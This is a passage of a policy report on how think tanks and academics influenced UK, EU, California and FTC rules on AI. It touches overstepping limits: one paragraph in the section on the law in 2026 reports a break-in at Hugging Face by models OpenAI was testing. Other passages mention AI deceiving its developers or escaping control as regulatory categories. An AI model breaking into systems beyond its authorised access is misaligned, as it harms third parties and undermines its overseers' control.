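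Companies also supplied some of the institute's leaders. Geoffrey Irving, its first research director, came from Google DeepMind, and Ian Hogarth, its first chair, was a technology investor. De Zoete had been a political adviser. Of the institute's best-known leaders, only Leung had worked at a policy centre, and she had worked at OpenAI after that.

GovAI's contribution is easier to see in the institute's ideas than in its staff. The two organisations have published papers together on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of other dangerous technologies have written safety cases for decades. In one of the joint papers, the researchers set out how a company could argue that its model is safe to release because it isn't good enough at hacking to raise the risk of cyberattacks much. In November 2024 GovAI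 and the institute also ran a conference on the safety frameworks that companies had promised to publish at a summit in Seoul that May. About 100 people from companies, universities and non-profits came to discuss 51 papers.

### What London did with the advice

GovAI advised British officials in several memos in 2023. The next year, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another British think tank, held a workshop on a planned law for frontier AI. In 2025 GovAI researchers published a long report on the history of British AI policy, in which they proposed a flexible regulator for the developers of the most advanced models that would work from broad principles.

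In October 2026 the institute still relied on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The weakness of such agreements had become clear the month before, when press reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

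Narayan said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country depending on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". GovAI's contacts in government did not win the argument for a regulator in three years, including one when a founder of the centre was advising the prime minister.

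The AI Security Institute has had more success in changing a prime minister's mind. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he quoted a letter from the institute as his source. The institute's directors published the letter the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

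Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. When Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the plan includes letting independent experts check how developers manage risks, and the institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

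Advisers rarely get such clear evidence that a leader has used their work, but the letter alone may not have caused the change. A cyberattack, apparently with help from AI, had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

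GovAI's connection to this is indirect. Leung had helped build the institute and had become its vice-chair two months earlier, but there is no public evidence that she worked on the letter. Burnham listened to officials in his own government, who had tested the models themselves. An outside centre could have written the same warning, but it could not have said that it had broken the latest models in its own tests.

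### Writing the EU code of practice

The EU gave a GovAI researcher a more direct role, as one of 13 independent experts chosen to write the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act sets only broad duties for companies that make these models and leaves the details to the code. The AI Office appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024, and about 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others signed up to comment.

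The drafters worked in four groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who had previously worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office, was a vice-chair of the group on how companies manage risk internally, which was chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

A vice-chair could do more than a witness or a commenter. He and his colleagues wrote the text, read the comments on it and decided which to accept. But the Commission and the member states then judged whether the code was good enough, and each company decided whether to sign it. The drafters also had to agree among themselves, and Schaake's group was one of four.

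Other drafters besides Anderljung had links to GovAI. His fellow vice-chair, Anka Reuel, had written a paper with GovAI's Jonas Schuett on how an AI company should design an ethics board. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair in Bengio's group, had written with Anderljung about making AI agents more visible to the public and regulators. By November 2025 Rajkumar was working for Anthropic, which had signed the code. None of this is improper, and in a field this small the drafters of any code would have known one another. But it means the drafters shared many assumptions before they began, for example about the value of safety frameworks.

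Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's in-house science service on which models and companies the Act covers. Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, then began tracking a second code, on telling people when they are dealing with AI. He published an analysis of how its rules might apply to AI agents, which can act online on someone's behalf.

### How the code changed and who signed it

The drafters published a first version in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The final code came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its long chapter on safety and security applies only to the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's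 order.

Companies complained throughout the drafting that the code went further than the Act. Google objected in early 2025 to the drafts' provisions on copyright and external testing. Some of the changes favoured the companies. The safety chapter went from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final code, partly because the drafters merged some of them. The final code still asks companies to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

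Rights groups were unhappy for the opposite reason. The third draft divided risks into those that every company with a powerful model had to assess and those that it only had to consider, and it put large-scale discrimination in the second group. The four compulsory risks were cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. The final code kept that list, but it also tells companies to think about fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

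This choice resembles the one that Horizon's critics feared in Washington. The compulsory risks are close to those that GovAI's funders care about most, and they don't include discrimination, which campaigners wanted on the list. This similarity doesn't show that GovAI caused the choice. The Act limits this chapter to "systemic" risks from the most capable models, Anderljung's group did not draw up the list of risks, and companies had their own reasons to prefer a short list.

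Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks lobbying, complained in 2025 that the model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants had much less contact with them. The complaint was fair. The drafters could reply that only the developers knew whether a rule was workable, but the same argument would justify giving any regulated industry a private hearing.

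About two dozen companies had signed the EU code of practice by the time the AI Act's duties began to apply in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, the leading French developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

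The code is voluntary, but it has had legal weight since the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Companies that have signed can use it to show that they are meeting their duties, while those that haven't must show this another way. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Policy researchers usually contribute through memos and secondments, which leave no visible trace in a law. Few see their drafting gain this kind of legal weight, as Anderljung and his colleagues did with the code's published text.

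His personal share of it is still unclear. The safety chapter is based on the idea that each company should write a safety framework and follow it, a subject on which GovAI had done more work than almost anyone. But many of the companies had promised at the Seoul summit to write such frameworks, before the drafters met. The drafters would probably have built the code on that promise whoever the vice-chairs were.

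### Advising regulators and the companies they regulate

While Anderljung was helping to write the code's rules on how companies manage risk, his colleagues at GovAI were advising companies on the same subject. In 2024 they commented on some developers' safety frameworks, the kind of document the code requires, and in 2025 this work became one of the centre's main activities. In 2026 its risk management team planned to study how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU.

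An accounting firm that did all of this would face hard questions about its independence. Researchers who have helped a company with its framework may be slow to conclude that the framework is inadequate. They may also come to see a rule as reasonable because the companies they know can meet it. Some GovAI staff can expect job offers from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a harsh rule or paper might make an offer less likely, even if nobody says so.

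GovAI's annual reports present work with both governments and companies as the purpose of the organisation. Its mission is to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions", and it counts companies among those institutions. This is reasonable, because safety frameworks are only a few years old and a regulator that wants to know whether one is any good needs advice from people who have seen several. GovAI learns more about what companies do by working with them, but governments would have no reason to trust it if it worked only for companies.

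The Centre's record also counts in its favour, because researchers who mainly wanted to please companies would have chosen other subjects. Its researchers criticised policies, convenient for developers, that let a company relax its precautions because a competitor has released a similar model without them. They designed a method for grading companies' safety frameworks and studied how outsiders could check that companies follow them. In 2023 Schuett argued that AI developers needed an internal audit team to tell the board what managers might not, which is almost exactly what OpenAI's directors lacked that November.

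The companies do not appear to pay for the advice either. GovAI names no AI developer among its donors, although several donors in 2024 were anonymous. It does have an indirect financial link to Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money reaches GovAI through Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested early in the company. A rule that hurt Anthropic would lose money for them or for the causes they have promised it to. But both have spent years paying for research that argues for tighter rules on companies like Anthropic, so their investments are a weak reason to distrust GovAI's work.

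Secrecy is a better reason for concern. GovAI's memos to British officials and comments to companies are mostly private, and it holds some meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This privacy helps officials and companies speak more freely, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what GovAI tells a developer with what it tells the regulator. GovAI also does not explain in its annual reports how it keeps the two kinds of work apart, whereas CSET publishes its rules on conflicts of interest. GovAI could address much of this concern by publicly naming the companies it advised between autumn 2024 and July 2025, when Anderljung was drafting rules for them.

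## California's university-led expert report and its 2025 AI safety law

GovAI's advice to British officials and AI companies is mostly private, but in California three scholars advised the governor in a public report. Less than four months later, he signed a law based partly on it. None of the scholars took a government job. Anyone can compare their report with the bill that failed before the report and with each version of the bill that became law.

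### The veto of SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the same number as in President Biden's order. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which later compared the bill with its successor, lists what developers would have had to do:

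- write safety protocols before training a model, and be able to shut it down completely;
- assess the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor to check that they were complying.

A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the definition of covered models. If a model caused deaths or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

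Wiener softened the bill in August after advice from industry. The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. The Hill reported that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had voiced concerns about it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving.

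The same day, Newsom named three people to help work out such rules, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank.

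Businesses welcomed the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)), and Google said it looked forward to working with the governor's initiative, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" but promised to work with the new group (Senator Scott Wiener's office).

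### How the group wrote its report

The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June 2025. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. Of the 23 authors, 14 were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. They contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions, and the acknowledgements list no funder.

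Some of the report's writers and reviewers had already advised other governments or clashed over earlier policies. The writers included Anka Reuel, a vice-chair for the EU code of practice, and Deborah Raji, who had warned that Washington's focus on catastrophic risks could crowd out attention to present harms. Two dozen outside experts reviewed the 18 March draft, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Helen Toner of CSET and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and several law professors.

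The group then published the draft with a feedback form and received more than 60 responses. Academics, companies and campaign groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The group summarised the comments without naming who made them, so outsiders can't always tell which requests came from companies.

The revised report lists its changes. It strengthens the criticism of rules that rely only on computing power, adds a discussion of whether compulsory disclosure could breach the constitutional right to free speech, and extends the treatment of whistleblowers to people who are not employees. Some respondents had objected to the report's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, which hid what they knew about the harm they caused, and pointed out that AI companies already publish safety reports. The revised report keeps the comparisons but says they are not meant to suggest that AI companies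 have the same motives.

The report mainly argued for "trust but verify". Companies know more than anyone else about their models, so a state should use that knowledge while letting outsiders check it. To show how little companies disclosed, the report cited an index of 14 major developers. On average, the developers scored 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once released. Bommasani and Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, had helped to create the index. The university researchers were therefore relying partly on their own work, though few others had measured the same thing.

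### The recommendations and the law

When the report came out, Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. On 8 July, three weeks after the report, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting to the bill. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Recommendation in the report | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 as signed | Result |
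|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish how they test for risks and reduce them | Yes | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Adopted |
| Companies disclose where training data comes from and how people use their models | No | No | Left out |
| Outsiders check companies' claims | Compulsory audits | Companies say how they use outside assessors | Weakened |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No | No | Left out |
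| Developers must report serious incidents, and users may | Yes, for developers | Yes, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
| Whistleblower protection covers dangers as well as lawbreaking, and perhaps contractors | Yes, for employees | Covers dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Partly adopted |
| Rules don't depend on computing power alone, or on general measures of company size | Computing power and training cost | Computing power and company revenue | Mostly not followed |
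| Officials can update the thresholds and replace them | State board could update them | Technology department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature | Weakened |

Most of these ideas were in SB 1047, and some were older still. The report's draft was so similar to the vetoed bill that MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* called the resemblance perhaps the draft's most surprising feature. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 lets a company release such a model as long as it publishes its risk assessment and doesn't mislead anyone about it.

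Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, citing two CSET papers. One, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, argued for the same combination. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted the recommendation and presented the bill's reporting system as a response to it. The link from a policy centre's paper to a statute is rarely documented this fully. But aviation and cybersecurity agencies already used similar systems, so legislators could have found the idea without CSET.

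SB 53's thresholds fit oddly with the report's advice. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it judged models by computing power, and the group he appointed advised against using that measure alone. Bommasani and colleagues accepted it only as a simple first filter, after which officials would look more closely. They also warned against general measures of company size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. SB 53 nevertheless uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold face the full set of duties only if they also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

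The revenue test can be defended. The report accepted that a state wanting to protect start-ups could exempt small firms, and firms below the revenue line must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. But Newsom signed a law with much the same scope as the one he had rejected, so his stated objection to SB 1047 probably mattered less to him than what the bill would have made companies do.

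### What changed between July and September

The bill came closest to the report in mid-July, when the Assembly privacy committee added several provisions that it credited to the working group. One required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee also added a $100 million revenue threshold, although the group had generally advised against such measures.

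Most of the larger cuts came within a week in early September. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the official summaries of each version, shows that the first round of amendments removed the audits. The second moved incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services and replaced the detailed safety protocol with a broader "frontier AI framework". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the two rounds to 2 and 5 September.

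By the time the legislature finished, it had also:

- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- taken away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the bill covered;
- let companies send their assessments of the risks from models they use internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them.

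However, lawmakers made one change that broadened the law, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told legislators that the last round of changes came from negotiations with the governor's office and others. In his view, it brought the text closer to the working group's recommendations, according to the CalMatters transcript. The new duties for smaller developers, which weren't in the July version, did bring it closer, but the final bill moved away from the report on audits and contractors. The committee credited the bill with "major provisions and recommendations" from the working group in July, and with "some" of the recommendations in September.

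The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as a large developer. The EU can fine AI companies up to 3% of annual revenue.

The law also covers only catastrophic harms, such as mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from AI-assisted weapons, crimes committed without human oversight, or models that escape control. The report drew on an international review that found the evidence for such dangers was still growing, while the evidence for bias, scams and privacy violations was already clear. Wiener had chosen the focus on catastrophes before the group existed, and Newsom said in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the preceding month. Both points count against seeing the law as another case of donors' favourite risks taking priority, as critics of the Horizon fellowships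 had feared.

### What people said about the report's weight

Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill. Their co-leads, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, were also careful when Newsom signed SB 53, saying that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Others went further. Encode AI (2025) said that the July amendments would "codify" the group's recommendations, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that the final law adopted key elements of the report. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the expanded bill drew on the report, but noted that the report endorsed no specific legislation.

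Newsom's words are better evidence than any of these descriptions. The group had written of California's approach to "the use, assessment, and governance of frontier AI". *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) says the law provides oversight of "the use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI. The report also suggests that California could provide a "blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders", and Newsom wrote of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Whoever drafted his message had almost certainly read the report closely.

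That establishes that the governor's office used the advice, but Newsom might have signed the same bill without the report, because the bill required much less of companies than SB 1047. Wiener had proposed most of the ideas a year earlier, so the group gave him little that was new, but it did give him recommendations that Newsom had requested and could not easily dismiss. The group probably helped most by giving Newsom a way to change his mind in public.

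The companies' reactions fit that explanation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote, and its co-founder Jack Clark praised it for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". An OpenAI spokesperson called the law a step towards harmonising state and federal rules, "if implemented correctly" (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Some trade groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill in September, though the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

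### The leaders' ties to industry

Li's appointment drew attention from the beginning. In its report on the veto, Fortune (2024) noted that her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million and that she had vocally opposed SB 1047. She had written in the magazine that the bill, though well intended, would harm American innovation. Wiener later used her involvement to argue for his new bill, telling a legislative committee that the working group included "one of the most vocal opponents" of the earlier one, according to a hearing transcript from CalMatters.

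As a founder of the AI company World Labs, Li had an obvious interest in how the state regulated AI. The report's author list gives her affiliation as Stanford and doesn't mention World Labs, an omission the group could easily have avoided. But the recommendations don't read like an attempt to protect the industry. They include outside assessment of companies' models and protection for researchers who find flaws in them, and both go further than the law eventually did. Legislators and the governor's office cut the audits from the bill months after the group had finished.

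Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust later, in January 2026, the month the law took effect. There is no public evidence that anyone discussed the post while he led the group, but joining the trust gave a co-author of the advice behind the law a say in who governed a company subject to it. Newsom had set no waiting period for the people he asked for advice, and a state that relies on unpaid outsiders would probably struggle to impose one.

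### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must publish their safety frameworks, but the law exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General and internal risk assessments from California's public records rules. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General will publish their first anonymised summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports from 1 January 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether any employee has used the new whistleblower protections. The technology department's first advice on the thresholds is also due by 1 January 2027.

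The break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing shows how much the September amendments may matter. The July 2025 version would have required companies to report any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". Breaking into another company's systems might well have qualified. The final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Two other categories of reportable incident require physical harm or a catastrophe. The last covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

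OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, but it probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it as a critical safety incident. Bommasani and colleagues share some responsibility for this, since they advised starting with a narrow definition so that important reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones. They also wanted officials to learn about unexpected dangers before those dangers caused disasters, and a rule that applies only after someone is hurt is poorly suited to that.

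### Other states and Congress

California was the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety, and New York now has one too. The New York and Illinois legislatures were already considering bills on safety protocols and yearly audits when the working group published its report, so the idea was not California's alone. Within California, SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

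The federal government had left states room to regulate AI. In summer 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to let states make their own AI rules, The American Bazaar reported. On the day Newsom signed Wiener's bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal bill under which companies would evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents. The House framework of June 2026 was also only a proposal.

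Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with federal rules in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Although his company supported SB 53, Clark said federal standards remained "essential" to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

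## AI Now Institute staff at the US Federal Trade Commission

In November 2021 three researchers from the AI Now Institute, a policy centre at New York University (NYU), took posts inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The California experts, by contrast, kept their university and think-tank jobs while they advised the governor. AI Now's staff worry more about surveillance, working conditions and the power of a few large companies than about catastrophes. The FTC can demand documents from companies, sue them and, through its settlements, make them delete an AI model.

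### What AI Now argues and who pays for it

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google, founded AI Now at NYU in 2017. Whittaker helped organise the 2018 walkout by Google staff over sexual harassment and left the company the next year. In its 2019 annual report, AI Now urged governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings until researchers had studied the risks. It also urged regulators to ban the use of emotion-detecting software in important decisions about people.

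The institute has since left the university. According to Fox News' *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups*, the institute's website listed four donors in 2023: George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. eBay founder Pierre Omidyar helped set up the last two. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of CSET and GovAI, was not on the list, so it apparently had no part in this case. Critics of Horizon had feared that its fellowships would crowd out concerns like AI Now's, but by then AI Now's researchers were advising a federal agency.

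### The advisers' posts

Lina Khan, a competition lawyer known for her criticism of Amazon, became chair of the FTC in June 2021. That November she brought in Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West as senior advisers on AI. Kak had been AI Now's director of global policy and had studied the regulation of biometric data, such as face scans. Myers West had been a research scholar there, working on technology and labour. The FTC announced that they would work with the agency's chief technology officer in an "informal AI Strategy Group". According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021), the appointments were likely to bring more attention to facial recognition.

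Fox names two more AI Now staff who advised the agency, Alejandro Calcaño and Varoon Mathur. It reports that by 2023 everyone on the institute's team page had advised the commission at some point. AI Now was a very small organisation, so this took only a handful of appointments, but the relationship was still unusually close for a policy centre and a regulator.

The FTC seems not to have paid Kak or Myers West. The job descriptions Fox quotes closely match the wording Khan gave senators in a letter about the agency's unpaid experts. It is unclear whether NYU or AI Now kept paying them.

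In that letter, published by the office of one of the senators, the FTC listed the unpaid experts' duties. They wrote memos, planned staff briefings and summarised technical research for case teams. They could also question engineers at the companies under investigation directly, which brought them much closer to enforcement than most policy researchers get. They could see confidential information when their work required it.

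Khan could appoint the AI Now staff without the other commissioners' agreement because a 1950 reorganisation plan gives the chair control of most hiring. The same plan reserves general policy for the full commission, so an adviser's idea needed majority support among the commissioners to become policy, even if Khan backed it.

Whittaker became president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, in September 2022. Signal is a non-profit, but it competes with WhatsApp. The FTC was then suing WhatsApp's owner, Meta, though Whittaker's announced post at the agency concerned AI, not that lawsuit. Kak and Myers West returned to run AI Now. By April 2023 they had published an AI Now report, *Confronting Tech Power*, and Myers West had written a Financial Times article urging competition authorities to break up AI.

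### Orders to delete models

The FTC has required companies that trained models on illegally obtained data to delete the models as well as the data. Deleting only the data would leave a company with most of the benefit, because the model has already learned from it. AI Now's staff had reason to like this remedy, but they did not bring it to the agency. The commission had used a version of it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. In January 2021, when Republicans still held a majority on the commission, its settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, required the company to delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, was arguing that year for wider use of the remedy.

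Under Khan the commission used the remedy in several more cases, including:

- **WW International**, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in March 2022 over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.
- **Ring**, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, agreed in May 2023 to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully.
- **Rite Aid**, a pharmacy chain, accepted a five-year ban in December 2023 on using facial recognition to watch its customers. It also had to delete the images and any models made from them. The FTC said the system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and more often in Black and Asian areas.

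The WW settlement came four months after the advisers arrived, so the investigation must have started before they arrived. The Ring and Rite Aid settlements came after they had left, though the investigations may have overlapped with their time at the agency. The Rite Aid case is the closest to AI Now's published views, since the institute had called for limits on facial recognition for years. Its advisers could have helped the staff who built the case, but there is no public evidence that they did, and Alvaro Bedoya, who joined the commission in 2022, was also an expert on facial recognition.

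Fox draws a similar connection over biometric data. AI Now called for stricter rules in its April 2023 report, and about a month later the FTC adopted a policy statement on the misuse of such data. Agencies take much longer than a month to draft such statements, so the report can't have been the main cause. Kak's earlier work inside the agency is a more plausible influence. Fox also says that the FTC began developing rules on AI data collection that same month, but it had started earlier. Khan (2022), in *Questions for the Record*, told senators that the public could already comment on a possible rule on commercial surveillance. The FTC opened that process while Kak and Myers West were probably still advising it, so they may well have contributed. The commission hadn't proposed a rule by the time Khan left.

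### Where the advisers' names appear

The FTC sometimes thanks by name the people who worked on a document, which gives outsiders an unusual way to trace an adviser's work. Fox found that the agency credited AI Now staff in a 2022 report to Congress and in at least two website posts in 2023.

The report was probably *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, which the commission sent to Congress in June 2022. Congress had asked how AI could help find and remove harmful material online. The FTC warned against relying on AI for this, a position AI Now's researchers would have endorsed. Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner, voted against sending the report. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms* (2022), he complained that the agency had not consulted outside experts as Congress had asked. Within two months, other Republicans were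 objecting that Khan had brought in too many outsiders.

### Cloud companies and AI developers

In March 2023 the FTC asked the public for information about cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power. In the post that opened the inquiry, the agency thanked 11 staff members, none of them from AI Now, and listed similar work by regulators in the UK, France, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It therefore had plenty of reasons to study the subject without AI Now's encouragement.

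AI Now took part as an outsider. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, argued that concentration in the cloud market was producing concentration in AI. They reasoned that bigger models need more computing power, and that start-ups have to make deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft because those companies control most of the computing power that developers can rent. The three companies also build or invest in AI models, so when chips are scarce they have a reason to keep them for those models, and their other customers lose out.

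Vipra and Myers West took some of their evidence from CSET, citing Saif Khan's papers on the chip supply chain. Those papers were part of the research that had made the case for export controls, in which CSET examined how the US could use the small number of suppliers to deny technology to China. AI Now applied the same evidence to the question of how to stop three American companies from dominating an industry at home.

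They wanted the FTC to consider "structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies, which could mean separating their cloud business from their AI models. They also asked it to act against companies that tie one product to another, and to clarify when a company may lawfully train models on customers' data. Their examples of deals between developers and cloud companies included those between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Google.

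In a later post about the inquiry, the FTC asked how cloud providers would respond to a limited supply of AI chips, which was one of AI Now's concerns. In January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about their investments and partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later, three days before Khan's term as chair ended. They reported that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, a say in their decisions. The developers had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers.

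The findings are close to what AI Now had argued in 2023, but the FTC could have reached them without AI Now. The partnerships were worth billions of dollars and were front-page news, and British regulators had begun asking about Microsoft and OpenAI the month before the FTC issued its orders. The FTC's original questions in March 2023 already covered AI products that depend on cloud providers. Even if the former AI Now advisers had the influence that Fox suggests, FTC staff proposed nothing like the structural remedies the advisers had asked for most plainly.

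### The audit and the senators

The FTC's inspector general reported in August 2022 on the agency's use of unpaid experts. The audit found that the agency lacked "a comprehensive system of controls" over them and recruited them without uniform or transparent procedures (FTC Office of Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2022). It recommended written agreements setting out what each expert could and could not do. The practice began late in the first Trump administration and grew under Khan (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts*, 2022). The audit summary doesn't name any adviser or accuse anyone of breaking the law.

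Eight Republican senators wrote to Khan later that month, including Ted Cruz, who would challenge RAND over the executive order two years later. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Lee (2022), quotes the audit's most awkward finding, that some job descriptions came close to a "policy" function reserved for federal employees. For example, the FTC wrote in its *Justification and Approval of Employment of Expert/Consultant* for Andrea Matwyshyn, a Penn State law professor with no apparent link to AI Now, that she would "play an integral role in the Commission's strategic direction".

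The senators said that 14 unpaid consultants worked in the FTC's policy planning office. Khan replied that only nine were unpaid consultants or experts, and that most of the others were on loan from other agencies. She said they reported to FTC managers, disclosed their finances in confidence, and signed non-disclosure agreements. The agency amended their job descriptions to state that they would not determine policy.

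Fox emphasises that the same amendments added support for "cases and enforcement matters" to Kak's and Myers West's duties. This looks less sinister given that the auditors had criticised the FTC for not writing down what its experts did. The new descriptions may simply have recorded work the two were already doing. If so, the original descriptions had left out the work that companies under investigation would have cared about most.

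House Republicans raised similar objections in October, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022). Murphy's *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants* (2022) reports that Khan defended the programme again in December but did not hand over every document the Republicans wanted. The inspector general has since closed at least the first two of the audit's three recommendations.

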